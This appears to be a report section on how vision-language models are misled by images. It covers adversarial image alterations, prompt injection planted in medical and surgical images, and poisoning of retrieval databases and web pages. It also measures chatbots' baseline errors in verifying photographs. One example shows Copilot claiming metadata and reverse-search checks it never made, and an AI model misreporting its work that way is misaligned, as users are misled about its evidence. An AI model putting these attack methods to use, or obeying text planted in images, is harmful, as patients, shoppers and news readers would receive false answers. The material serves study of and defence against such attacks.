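The researchers saw the same result with screenshots of news articles. One article named the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and reported his death. When the researchers altered the whole screenshot toward a picture of Musk and asked who the person was, every model except Llama 4 Maverick named Musk in every attempt, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which usually refuse to identify people. When they altered only the photograph and left the text alone, the attack failed on every model. It also failed when they asked what the article said about the person, because that question directed the model to the text.

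Long answers can reveal the mismatch. Grok recommended a worn-out pair of shoes over a new pair and praised the worn pair's "Air Jordan styling", which would puzzle a user who could see that the shoes had no brand. Its full answer about Tylenol named Roaccutane, and it left out that name only when asked for a single sentence.

The question about Roaccutane also asked for just the bottom line, and one of the watch questions allowed only "left", "middle" or "right". An attacker who asks in public can add such a condition, but an ordinary user who asks privately usually won't, and may then get an explanation about a product they don't have. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues propose fuller explanations as one remedy.

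Attentive viewers can sometimes see the alteration, especially in large, sharp pictures. When Claude Opus 4.6 was shown a generated picture of a woman beside its altered copy, it described two people of different genders. Grok and ChatGPT made similar mistakes. When the researchers asked which picture someone had tampered with, all three models identified the right one but still didn't recognise it as a copy of the other.

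Fainter alterations mislead models less reliably. In the identity test, the models almost never gave the attacker's intended name when the alteration was limited to 4 out of 255, and gave it much more often at a limit of 16 than at 8.

Finally, the researchers chose their pictures and targets by hand, and some combinations work better than others, so the results don't show what would happen with a random picture. But a real attacker would also choose carefully, and could test each picture on the target model from a private account before posting it.

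### Newer models and fainter alterations

Companies have since released newer versions of several of these models, and the attack still works on them. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested five in August 2026 for *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They asked the models to briefly describe each of 1,000 altered pictures, and counted the attack as successful when another model judged the description similar enough to a description of the target picture. The attack succeeded in 55.7 to 61.4 percent of cases on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6 percent on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

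Jia and colleagues drew their target pictures at random, so hand-picking can't explain these rates. But they allowed changes of up to 16 out of 255, twice the usual limit in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and a request for a description is less demanding than a question about a medicine. Their method matches small regions of the two pictures as well as the whole pictures, and it makes the alteration more likely to survive changes in brightness and colour. Saving the pictures as JPEGs, which weakened some of the poisoning attacks, had little effect here, lowering the average success rate from 85.5 to 80.3 percent in a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models.

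Newer models aren't always harder to mislead. In one test in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), an earlier method succeeded in 85 percent of cases on GPT-4o but only 17 percent on Claude 3.5. When Jia and colleagues ran the same method on later models, it succeeded in 28.5 percent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 53.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.8. The two studies had different setups, so their results are only roughly comparable. GPT-5.5 was also less resistant to Jia and colleagues' own method, which succeeded in 69.6 percent of cases.

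In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report similar results for GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To find where an alteration would have the most effect, they covered parts of each picture and watched how an open model's description changed. Their altered pictures misled the commercial models in up to 93 percent of cases, without any trial queries to those models.

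Much fainter alterations are enough if the attacker has a copy of the model itself, as anyone can with Qwen3-VL. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, used an unusually strict test. The model had to name the target as the main object, confirm that it was there and deny that the original object was there. These are their results for Qwen3-VL:

| Largest change to a colour value | Model confirms the target | Target fully replaces the original |
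|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4 out of 255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8 out of 255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

With changes limited to 4 out of 255, this attack replaced the original in more than a third of cases, while Zhang and colleagues' identity swaps almost never worked on closed models at that limit. Much of the visible noise in attacks on closed models is therefore needed because the attacker doesn't have the model. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar also kept their alterations faint by not requiring them to survive compression or resizing.

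The gap between the two columns shows that a description that mentions the target may still mention the original, so Jia and colleagues' success rates don't mean that the original content disappeared from the answers.

The model often combined the two scenes in one description. After the researchers altered a picture of a dog on sunlit stone steps toward a picture of a cat, Qwen3-VL described a tabby cat lying on the steps. This might make a false answer more convincing when the two objects are alike, because the rest of the description matches what the user sees.

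### Misleading text inside a picture

Attackers can also exploit the reading ability that protects a medicine box by putting false words in the picture. This method is much simpler because it requires no encoder and no search for pixel changes. According to *QuISE* (2026), researchers showed in 2021 that a misleading label, such as the name of a different object, could override what a picture showed when CLIP classified it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a later benchmark in which misleading text reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percent across 99 models. Handwritten text had much the same effect as text added digitally.

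Words added to an image can act as false evidence, like a wrong label, or as an instruction to the model. Planting an instruction is called prompt injection. Unlike in the attacks above, the model perceives the image correctly but follows the attacker's instruction.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, studied instructions in medical images. They collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy pictures, tissue slides and photographs of skin. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without a planted instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. Across 594 attacks, the models missed far more of the cancers:

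| Model | Missed without the instruction | Missed with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column shows that even without an attack, these models missed between a sixth and two fifths of cancers that the researchers had chosen for being easy to see. The second column combines instructions inside the image with others in the written question or a preceding image.

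A doctor might not notice the text. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, tiny or very faint text did about as much harm as large, clear text. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive images from outside providers, so someone could plant the text without access to the hospital or the model.

All four models date from 2024, but a follow-up found the same weakness in several later ones. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) asked models about 100 clips from surgical and endoscopic videos, with questions on topics such as bleeding, polyps and forgotten sponges. When misleading text stayed on the screen throughout, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent, OpenAI's o4-mini-high's from 65 to 24 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 70 to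 16 percent.

The false text could make a model miss visible bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. On ten clips with visible bleeding, a caption that denied it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100 to 77 percent. On ten clips without bleeding, a caption that asserted it reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70 to 3 percent. Text that resembled the device information normally shown on such a screen could also mislead a model. With this text, o4-mini-high was 50 percent accurate, no better than with an obvious caption, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was still 93 percent accurate.

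Zhang, Qadir and colleagues also had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. The caption made these assessments less accurate too. A user who reads the model's reasoning might therefore find a consistent but false account of the video.

Whether text in an image misleads a model depends on what the text says and on the model. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that text placed where a robot's camera could see it misled GPT-4o in 27.0 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4 percent and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0 percent. A sign that read "Have a nice day!" had no effect on any of them. The harm in that experiment was a wrong plan for the robot, so the rates don't apply directly to answers that people read.

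### How many people each attack reaches

Poisoned training data and doctored images can make a model output the same false sentence, but they affect different people and require different things from the attacker.

| | Poisoned training data | Doctored image |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the false answer | People who ask about the chosen subject, even with their own photographs | People who ask about that image |
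| Which models give it | The model trained on the data | Often several models, including closed ones |
| What the attacker must do | Get examples into the training set | Get the image in front of people |
| Testing beforehand | Hard for a closed model | Possible from an ordinary account |

The driver's own photograph of the check engine light is therefore safe from this attack, but a product photograph, a scan from another clinic or a picture in a social media post may not be.

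Doctoring an image is also faster than poisoning training data. Poisoned data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it and releases the model, whereas an attacker can alter a news photograph on the day of the event.

One altered image can still reach many people. If it misleads Grok in a public reply on X, everyone who reads the thread sees the false answer. An attacker can also reuse an alteration. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single pattern that steers many different pictures toward the same target. On pictures not used to make the pattern, it succeeded against GPT-4o 23.7 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. That would save work for someone with a large catalogue of product photographs, but they would still have to add the pattern to each one.

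People who share a doctored image also spread the attack, even without the original file. Zhang and colleagues found that a screenshot of any altered picture in their paper was enough to mislead a reverse image search.

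## What happens when the model looks up its answer in poisoned sources?

Many VLM systems search a database or the web before answering and pass what they find to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This supplies facts the model never learned and can reduce hallucinations, but it also makes retrieval poisoning possible.

### How a planted record reaches the answer

Suppose the driver asks about the warning light in a car company's app, which searches a database of pictures with accompanying text. The system has already computed an embedding for every record. When the question arrives, it computes one for the query too. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, describe an arrangement that adds the embeddings of a picture and its text:

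query = F(driver's photo) + G(driver's question)

record = F(record's picture) + G(record's text)

F is the image encoder and G is the text encoder. The system fetches the few records most similar to the query. The VLM then receives the photo, the question and the fetched records, and writes its answer.

A planted record must therefore rank high enough for the system to fetch it, and it must also change the answer. In the invented example below, the system averages a picture score and a text score for each record, then fetches the three records with the highest averages.

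| Record | Picture score | Text score | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: engine light, "this symbol means low fuel" | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Genuine: engine light, "this symbol means an engine fault" | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Planted: engine light, "my new car" | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Genuine: fuel light, "this symbol means low fuel" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Planted: petrol station, "the engine symbol means low fuel" | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 5 |

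The petrol station record contains the false answer, but the model never receives it. The model does receive the "my new car" record, but that record contains nothing false about the light. Only the first record both contains the false answer and reaches the model. The model also receives the genuine manual page, though, and may base its answer on that instead. An attacker can make the false answer more likely by planting several records like the first, which would push the manual page off the list.

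Three studies tested different ways to meet these conditions. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) paired pictures with false text. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put the falsehood inside the picture, and Ju and colleagues used pictures that contain no falsehood.

| | *Poisoned-MRAG* | Liang and colleagues | Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 481,782 or 335,135 image-text pairs | Up to 30,000 pictures | 481,782 image-text pairs |
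| Planted items per question | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| User's question | Picture and text | Text only | Picture and text |
| What counts as success | The attacker's chosen answer | The attacker's chosen answer | Any wrong answer where search had produced a right one |
| Success rate | Up to 98% | 40.16–65.40% | 77.6% on average |

### False text beside a picture

*Poisoned-MRAG* assumes that the attacker knows which picture and question to target. In the simpler version of the attack, the planted record combines text that supports the false answer with a copy of the user's picture, so the record ranks high in the search. In the clean-label version, the planted picture matches the false text, and the attacker alters its pixels so that the system represents it as similar to the user's picture. This applies the idea behind feature collision to search instead of training.

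Five planted pairs per question were a tiny part of either database, but their share matters little because a planted record only has to outrank the others that resemble the query. The models in this study date from around 2024. In *PoisonedEye*, also from 2025, a single planted record could change the answer to a chosen question. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) changed only the descriptive information attached to the images, not the images themselves, and reached success rates of up to 91 percent.

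All these attacks rely on the model reading the attacker's text. Some systems discard the text that arrives with a picture and have a model write a new caption. When Ju and colleagues planted pictures with misleading text in such a system, the attack succeeded in only 2.3 percent of cases.

### A false detail inside the picture

Liang and colleagues' attack works without any text. They took a genuine picture that answered a question and used an image editor to change the relevant detail. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, for example, an attacker would edit the foot. These are ordinary, visible edits, unlike the faint alterations in an adversarial image, so the attacker doesn't need to know which encoder or VLM the system uses.

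Editing the rooster's toes rarely hurts the picture's ranking in retrieval. A captioning model will usually describe a rooster in a yard without mentioning its toes, so the caption remains accurate and the system still retrieves the picture for questions about roosters. The VLM then focuses on the foot because the question is about toes.

The researchers tested 1,260 edited pictures with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus. They added the pictures to two collections of everyday photographs, and the system fetched only the top-ranked picture. On the larger version of one collection, with captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fetched the edited picture for 79.8 percent of questions. Given the edited picture, the same model gave the false answer 69.5 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the whole attack's success:

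0.798 × 0.695 ≈ 0.55

The measured rate for this combination of model, captions and collection can't be read off exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's highest rate on that collection was 55.9 percent when the system searched by captions and 59.0 percent when the system compared the question with the pictures directly.

Liang and colleagues first asked each model the questions without search. When a model had answered correctly, the edited picture still changed its answer to the false one 62.4 percent of the time. But a model that ignored the pictures it received would lose the benefit of searching, since genuine pictures raised average accuracy from 49.3 to 83.6 percent.

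Once the model had the edited picture, it gave the false answer in 86.9 percent of cases when the edit changed a colour and 53.9 percent when it changed the layout of a scene. In a smaller test, fetching three pictures instead of one lowered the average rate of false answers from 70.6 to 63.1 percent.

These rates cover only the roughly 73 percent of edits that passed an automatic check. The planted pictures may also have had little competition, because a collection of everyday photographs is unlikely to contain many genuine pictures of the same rare bird or landmark.

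In one respect, this attack is harder for a user to catch than an adversarial image, where the user can still see what the picture really shows. Here the user sees the same false detail as the model, so opening the edited picture to check the answer would seem to confirm it.

### Displacing the right evidence

Ju and colleagues attacked the search step without choosing a false answer for the model to give. They altered the pixels of pictures unrelated to the question so that the search system ranked them near the top, where they displaced the records that contain the answer. The database then generated a caption for each picture, so a reviewer would find only irrelevant pictures with correct descriptions.

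In one example, a user submitted a photograph of a grapevine. The model couldn't identify the species on its own but correctly named it *Vitis labrusca* when the search returned genuine records. After the attack, it answered "Unknown".

The experiment used 1,000 questions, three search encoders and four open VLMs, and the system fetched three records for each question. A single planted picture often left enough genuine evidence for a correct answer. In a test of one encoder that compared only pictures, the system fetched at least one planted picture for every question, whether the attacker had planted one or three. But the attack succeeded 22.8 percent of the time with one planted picture and 95.2 percent with three.

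The attack's average success rate of 77.6 percent covers only questions that a model got wrong without searching and right with a clean search. There were between 35 and 262 of these, depending on the encoder, the VLM and the scoring method. The rate also counts "Unknown" as a success, although that answer isn't deceptive. Over all the questions, average accuracy was 17.4 percent without a search, 30.4 percent with a clean search and about 17 percent after the attack. On average, the attack cancelled the benefit of searching but didn't make the models less accurate than they were without a search.

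The attacker doesn't need to predict the exact wording of a question. When the researchers rephrased the questions, 84.4 percent of the successful attacks still worked. Attacks using a set of 75 pictures shared among 25 categories of question succeeded 51.6 percent of the time on average, so one picture can affect many users.

However, the attacker needs a copy of the search system's image encoder. Pictures made for one encoder reached the top three search results with another in only 3 percent of cases. Alterations that mislead the VLM itself, rather than its search system, carry over to other models far more often. A company that uses a public encoder is therefore much more exposed to this attack than one with its own.

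### Faster to start and easier to undo

Unlike poisoned training data, a planted record can affect answers as soon as the search system includes it. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described publishing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He based the ranking on a contest he had invented and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it.

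A planted record should also be easier to remove than poison in a model. Ju and colleagues' attack changed neither the models nor the original records, so deleting the planted pictures should restore the earlier search results without retraining. But somebody has to find those pictures first, which is difficult because their captions are correct.

On the open web, no single person can delete every copy of a false story. When a reporter at Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself at the top, the AI still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had mentioned his story by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. A false page that stays online may also end up in a later model's training data, and deleting the page wouldn't remove it from that data.

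### Who can add material to the sources?

In the three database studies, the researchers added the planted records themselves. Whether an outsider could do so depends on the system. A shop that accepts product photographs from sellers has to let strangers add pictures, but an attacker would probably need an employee's help or a stolen account to add anything to a manufacturer's library of repair manuals. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes medical databases as typically uniform and highly trusted. That should make it harder to plant a record in them, but staff may also have less reason to question one that is already there.

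Public forums and wikis are much more open. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined AI systems that run many web searches to write a report. The searches often led to the same few pages that anyone can edit, which limits how much they dilute a single false page. In a simulation with 460 questions about dietary supplements, poisoning one page made the reports recommend a fake compound 10 percent of the time.

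Anyone can also publish a new web page, though a search engine may not show it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this on the live web in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. A data void is a subject on which little reliable material exists, such as a supplement with a newly invented name. The researchers chose 56 such subjects, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them.

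Material from the planted pages appeared in 31 percent of the tests. For planted pages on websites that search engines could find more easily, the figure was 42.3 percent. These figures count any appearance, including a bare link, so they don't show how often a chatbot endorsed the content. But only 26.8 percent of the answers that used or cited a planted page carried a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

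Guerra and colleagues asked only written questions, but the same weakness could affect questions about pictures. A parent might photograph a bottle of the invented supplement and ask whether it is safe for a child. A VLM that reads the name on the label and searches for it would find the same planted page. Zhang and colleagues found that doctored pictures can also corrupt a reverse image search. The model might then retrieve pages about the wrong product.

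### From test databases to the web

A database of 481,782 records is plausible for a company but tiny compared with the web. A larger collection makes the attack harder because it is more likely to contain something that outranks the planted record. When Liang and colleagues enlarged one collection from 1,000 to 30,000 pictures, the share of planted pictures that the system fetched fell from 92.8 to 79.8 percent with the best captioning model and from 81.1 to 57.2 percent with the worst. That range of sizes is too narrow to predict what would happen among billions of pages.

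Real systems also process material in ways that many experiments leave out. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) altered text documents that already ranked near the top of a search, then ran the search again. About a fifth of the attacks failed in the second search because the changes had made the documents less relevant. *Confundo* (2026) reports that real systems split long documents into chunks, which can break up the planted text, and that even slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effect. Both studies concern text, so their figures don't apply directly to images.

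The number of genuine records about a subject is a better guide to the risk than the size of the whole collection. A false page about check engine lights would have to outrank many genuine ones, but the web may contain no genuine pages about a new supplement, so an attacker's page would have none to outrank.

### How chatbots handled state propaganda

Governments have the motive and means to fill the web with false stories. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

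The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time on average, which was better than many researchers had feared. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot pointed out that the question was based on a false claim.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only complete failures to challenge a story. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google disputed the method, saying that some of the "failed" answers included useful context and that such questions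 were rare.

Poor sources still seemed to affect some answers. State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Meta AI wrongly attributed one false story to a French magazine and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Microsoft's search engine no longer generates a summary for the failed questions that NPR shared with the company. An operator can therefore suppress a known false answer without retraining a model, but this does little against false stories that nobody has reported.

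The results also depend on the language and the chatbot. In English, ChatGPT warned that the figures for a supposed petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard found that DeepSeek, asked about the same petition in Mandarin, cited Russian state media to support the false claim, and Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site. In a separate NewsGuard audit, reported in Mediaweek's *Study* (2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time.

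The NPR experiment used only written questions, so it didn't test how well the chatbots would have handled a misleading photograph. The questions were about news stories that fact-checkers had already examined, which gave the chatbots a chance of finding reliable material. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Guerra and colleagues created those conditions with their planted pages, and the same conditions may also arise when someone photographs an unfamiliar product that few people have written about.

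## Where do people meet AI answers about images, and how often are they wrong without any attack?

AI systems make many mistakes about images even without an attack. Fact-checkers and researchers have measured these mistakes in public replies on X, in the summaries above Google's visual search results, and in chatbots. Their results give a baseline for judging the attacks described so far, and show why a user who gets a false answer can rarely tell what caused it.

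### What people see, and who else sees it

On X, a user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly in the thread. Wack and Warren (2026) found in *Fact-check?* that Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer in early 2026. Only 30.4 percent of its answers named or linked a source, while 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence.

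Google Lens searches the web for pictures that resemble the one a user submits. An "AI overview" sometimes appears above the results, with a short description of the picture, links to related pages and a note that AI responses may include mistakes. Only the person searching sees the overview, but they read it before the results, even if they only wanted to find the original photograph.

Users of chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can upload a picture, ask a question about it and follow up with more. Nobody else sees the exchange unless the user shares it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) notes that most assistants on social media also work privately, including Meta AI on Instagram. Grok is the exception because it replies publicly on X, which is why so much of the evidence about real use comes from that platform.

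In some other products, the person who depends on the answer has little chance to check it against the picture. When a shopping agent recommends a product, the user may never look closely at the photograph the agent based its choice on. In one of the attacks above, such an agent recommended a candy watch. A clinical tool may draft a description of a scan for a doctor, and the patient may not know that a model wrote it. Apps such as Be My Eyes describe photographs to blind people, who can't check the description against the picture. The measurements below don't cover these products and shouldn't be read as their error rates.

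### How many people ask

Renault, Mosleh and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, two AI assistants on X, between February and September 2025, according to Wack and Warren. In an earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, such requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two assistants.

Few of these requests seem to be about whether a picture is genuine. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok, a 10 percent sample from January and February 2026. Among those with an answer, only 5 percent concerned the authenticity of an image or video, while about 90 percent concerned a stated fact. The 5 percent is probably too low, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this" but not "is this real", a natural way to ask about a photograph. Even so, if the share holds for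 all requests of this kind, people asked Grok about the authenticity of images and videos about 24,000 times in those two months, or about 400 times a day.

A typical answer reaches few people. Bobek and colleagues studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X, in the spring of 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, and 76.8 percent of the users asked Grok only once. Some of this use may have been early curiosity. The median doesn't show how many people saw the most widely read replies, and an attacker who wanted an audience would choose a post that was already spreading.

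Human corrections are much rarer than Grok's answers. In X's Community Notes system, users write explanations and other users rate them before X displays them. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3 percent of the posts that people had asked Grok about, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that people wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from the earlier trend. If Grok is replacing some of this work, fewer of its mistakes will have human corrections beside them.

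### Genuine photographs that chatbots called fake

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists. It asked whether each picture was real and who took it, where, and when. According to *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), only 14 of 280 queries, or 5 percent, produced the correct place, date and photographer. OpenAI's GPT-5, the newest model in the test, did best and succeeded a little more than a quarter of the time.

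This is a strict standard. Someone who wants to know whether a photograph shows a flood in Spain doesn't need the photographer's name, and the chatbots were better at places than at dates or names. Whether a picture is real is closer to what people ask. All ten photographs were genuine and widely published, yet every model called at least one of them AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six. Sometimes a model called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the reverse.

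The Tow Center's ten photographs are too few for precise rates, but the result is relevant to the attack that made six models call altered historical photographs fake, because models sometimes call unaltered photographs fake too. The Tow Center's figures can't serve as a baseline for that attack, though, because its pictures were less famous and most of its models were older.

### Searching for a picture with words

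A traditional reverse image search, such as TinEye, computes a kind of fingerprint from a picture's colours, shapes and textures and looks for matches in a database. The Tow Center found that the chatbots usually described the picture in words instead, searched the web with those words, and refined the search until they reached an answer.

One description can fit many pictures. The model o4-mini-high mistook a photograph of a kitchen in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake for one taken in Ukraine in the first weeks of the Russian invasion. Both photographs showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling, so the same search terms fit both.

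The method sometimes works. Given a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity used a Spanish-looking number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy brown water to find the right place, date and photographer. Grok used many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and placed the flood in Venice, Italy. After a mistake like that, the later steps are unlikely to succeed, because a search for photographs of floods in Venice won't find a photographer who was in Valencia.

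Other errors may come from the training data. Most of the models recognised the Vatican in a photograph of Pope Leo XIV but identified him as an earlier pope, usually Pope Francis. The Tow Center suggests that the web contains far more pictures of the earlier popes, which would make "Francis" a more likely answer for a man in papal dress.

A chatbot's account of its own checks isn't reliable either. When asked about a photograph from the earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot gave an answer that listed checks it had not made: reading the file's metadata, running reverse searches on three services and consulting copyright records. It attributed the photograph to a "John Smith" in Moscow, but the uploaded screenshot had no such metadata. Readers who judge an answer by how thorough it sounds would trust this one more than an honest guess.

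Chatbots often look for visible flaws to judge whether a picture is AI-generated, but those flaws are disappearing. In September 2026, a picture that appeared to show Donald Trump kissing an assistant on a golf course spread widely. Novak (2026), in *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, asked Claude about it. Claude listed signs that pointed toward a real photograph, including natural blur, consistent light and anatomically correct hands. Copilot and ChatGPT gave similar answers. Mistakes in hands used to reveal generated pictures, but current generators can draw hands correctly, so correct hands are now very weak evidence that a photograph is real.

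Gemini checked the golf picture for SynthID, a watermark that Google adds to images made with its tools. It found none and replied that the picture might still be AI-generated. That was sensible, because a missing watermark rules out only generators that add one. The journalists Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) had earlier reported a worse result for Google in *AI's blind spot*. When Filipinos asked Google's AI search mode about a viral picture of a lawmaker wanted in a corruption case, it replied that the picture was authentic. A web developer had made the picture "for fun" with Google's own image generator, but a model that can generate a picture can't necessarily recognise it later.

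### When the search finds the false caption

Google Lens does compare the pictures themselves, but this can lead to a different mistake. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, submitted stills from misleading videos it had already investigated. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports that the overviews for at least ten clips failed to recognise fake material or made other false claims. Four repeated the false claim circulating with the clip on social media. One video appeared to show a crowd on a beach in Goa, India, but posts described it as asylum seekers arriving in Dover. The overview said the people were on "Dover Beach, a pebble beach on the coast of England".

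Google reproduced some of the errors and blamed the search results. Lens had correctly found the same picture elsewhere on the web, but in posts with false captions, and the overview had used those captions. Retrieval poisoning exploits the same route to the user.

Whoever wrote the Dover caption may well have wanted to deceive people, but nothing suggests that they had Google's model in mind. Someone who did want to make Lens give false answers could do much the same thing by posting an unaltered picture in several places with the same false caption.

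False captions don't explain all the errors. Full Fact also submitted stills from Arma 3, a military video game whose footage often circulates as real combat. Two of the stills were taken moments apart in one clip, but one overview described a missile defence system and the other a SpaceX rocket launch. These look like ordinary hallucinations. Full Fact's ten examples don't give an error rate for Lens, because it chose clips it knew to be misleading and the overviews changed between searches.

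### Tests in 2026

Newer models still make these mistakes. In February 2026 Full Fact's reporters began putting neutral questions about viral claims to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, once just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. It lists 33 from before publication, 27 of them about pictures or videos. Several models often made the same mistake. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window as real. Some errors went the other way, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a market fire was AI-generated.

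Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. OpenAI and Google also objected to the method. Full Fact had used the companies' programming interfaces instead of the consumer apps, and some of the Gemini models were out of date. Google said the Gemini website debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of image files. This last objection is the most serious for a report about images, because a model that gets only a link may never process the picture. Its wrong answer could then come from a poor search or a guess, so it wouldn't measure how well the model interprets images.

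A Spanish study avoided these problems by asking Grok on X itself. The fact-checking organisation Maldita.es and the University of Jaén followed 46 viral claims during the 2026 football World Cup. They asked Grok 278 times whether a post was real and got 107 answers, to which they added 210 answers that Grok had given to other users. They then compared all 317 with Maldita.es' own published verdicts. Maldita.es' *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026) reports these results:

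| What the question was about | Answers | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Images and videos | 245 | 49.4% |
| Written claims | 72 | 95.8% |
| All | 317 | 59.9% |

Nearly all the faulty answers, 124 of 127, concerned images or videos. The most common fault, in 81 answers, was failing to recognize that the material was manipulated or AI-generated. For instance, Grok said that an AI-generated video of a dog in a Brazil shirt seemed real. Grok also changed its verdict on the same material without new information, and its answers did not improve noticeably after Maldita.es published a fact-check.

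Grok is probably right more often about the pictures people ordinarily ask about, because a fact-checking organisation picks material that is likely to mislead. A few claims also attracted a large share of the answers, and accuracy rose to 66.8 percent when the researchers averaged the results claim by claim. These features of the sample don't explain the gap between pictures and text as easily, although the pictures may simply have been the more difficult cases.

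Maldita.es tested only Grok, and other chatbots sometimes do better on the same picture. Ten days after his article about the golf course, Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, reported on an altered photograph that appeared to show Elon Musk balancing cutlery on his finger at a White House dinner. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot replied that there wasn't enough evidence. But ChatGPT had leaned toward the wrong answer on the golf picture, so users can't avoid errors by relying on one chatbot.

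### Is Grok as good as a fact-checker?

By one measure, Grok did nearly as well as professional fact-checkers, which seems to contradict the findings above. Renault, Mosleh and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

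Small changes in the sample or the model can evidently change the result of this comparison, which makes it less reassuring. In the earlier version of the study, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference. The versions of Grok that developers can use directly did better than the bot on X.

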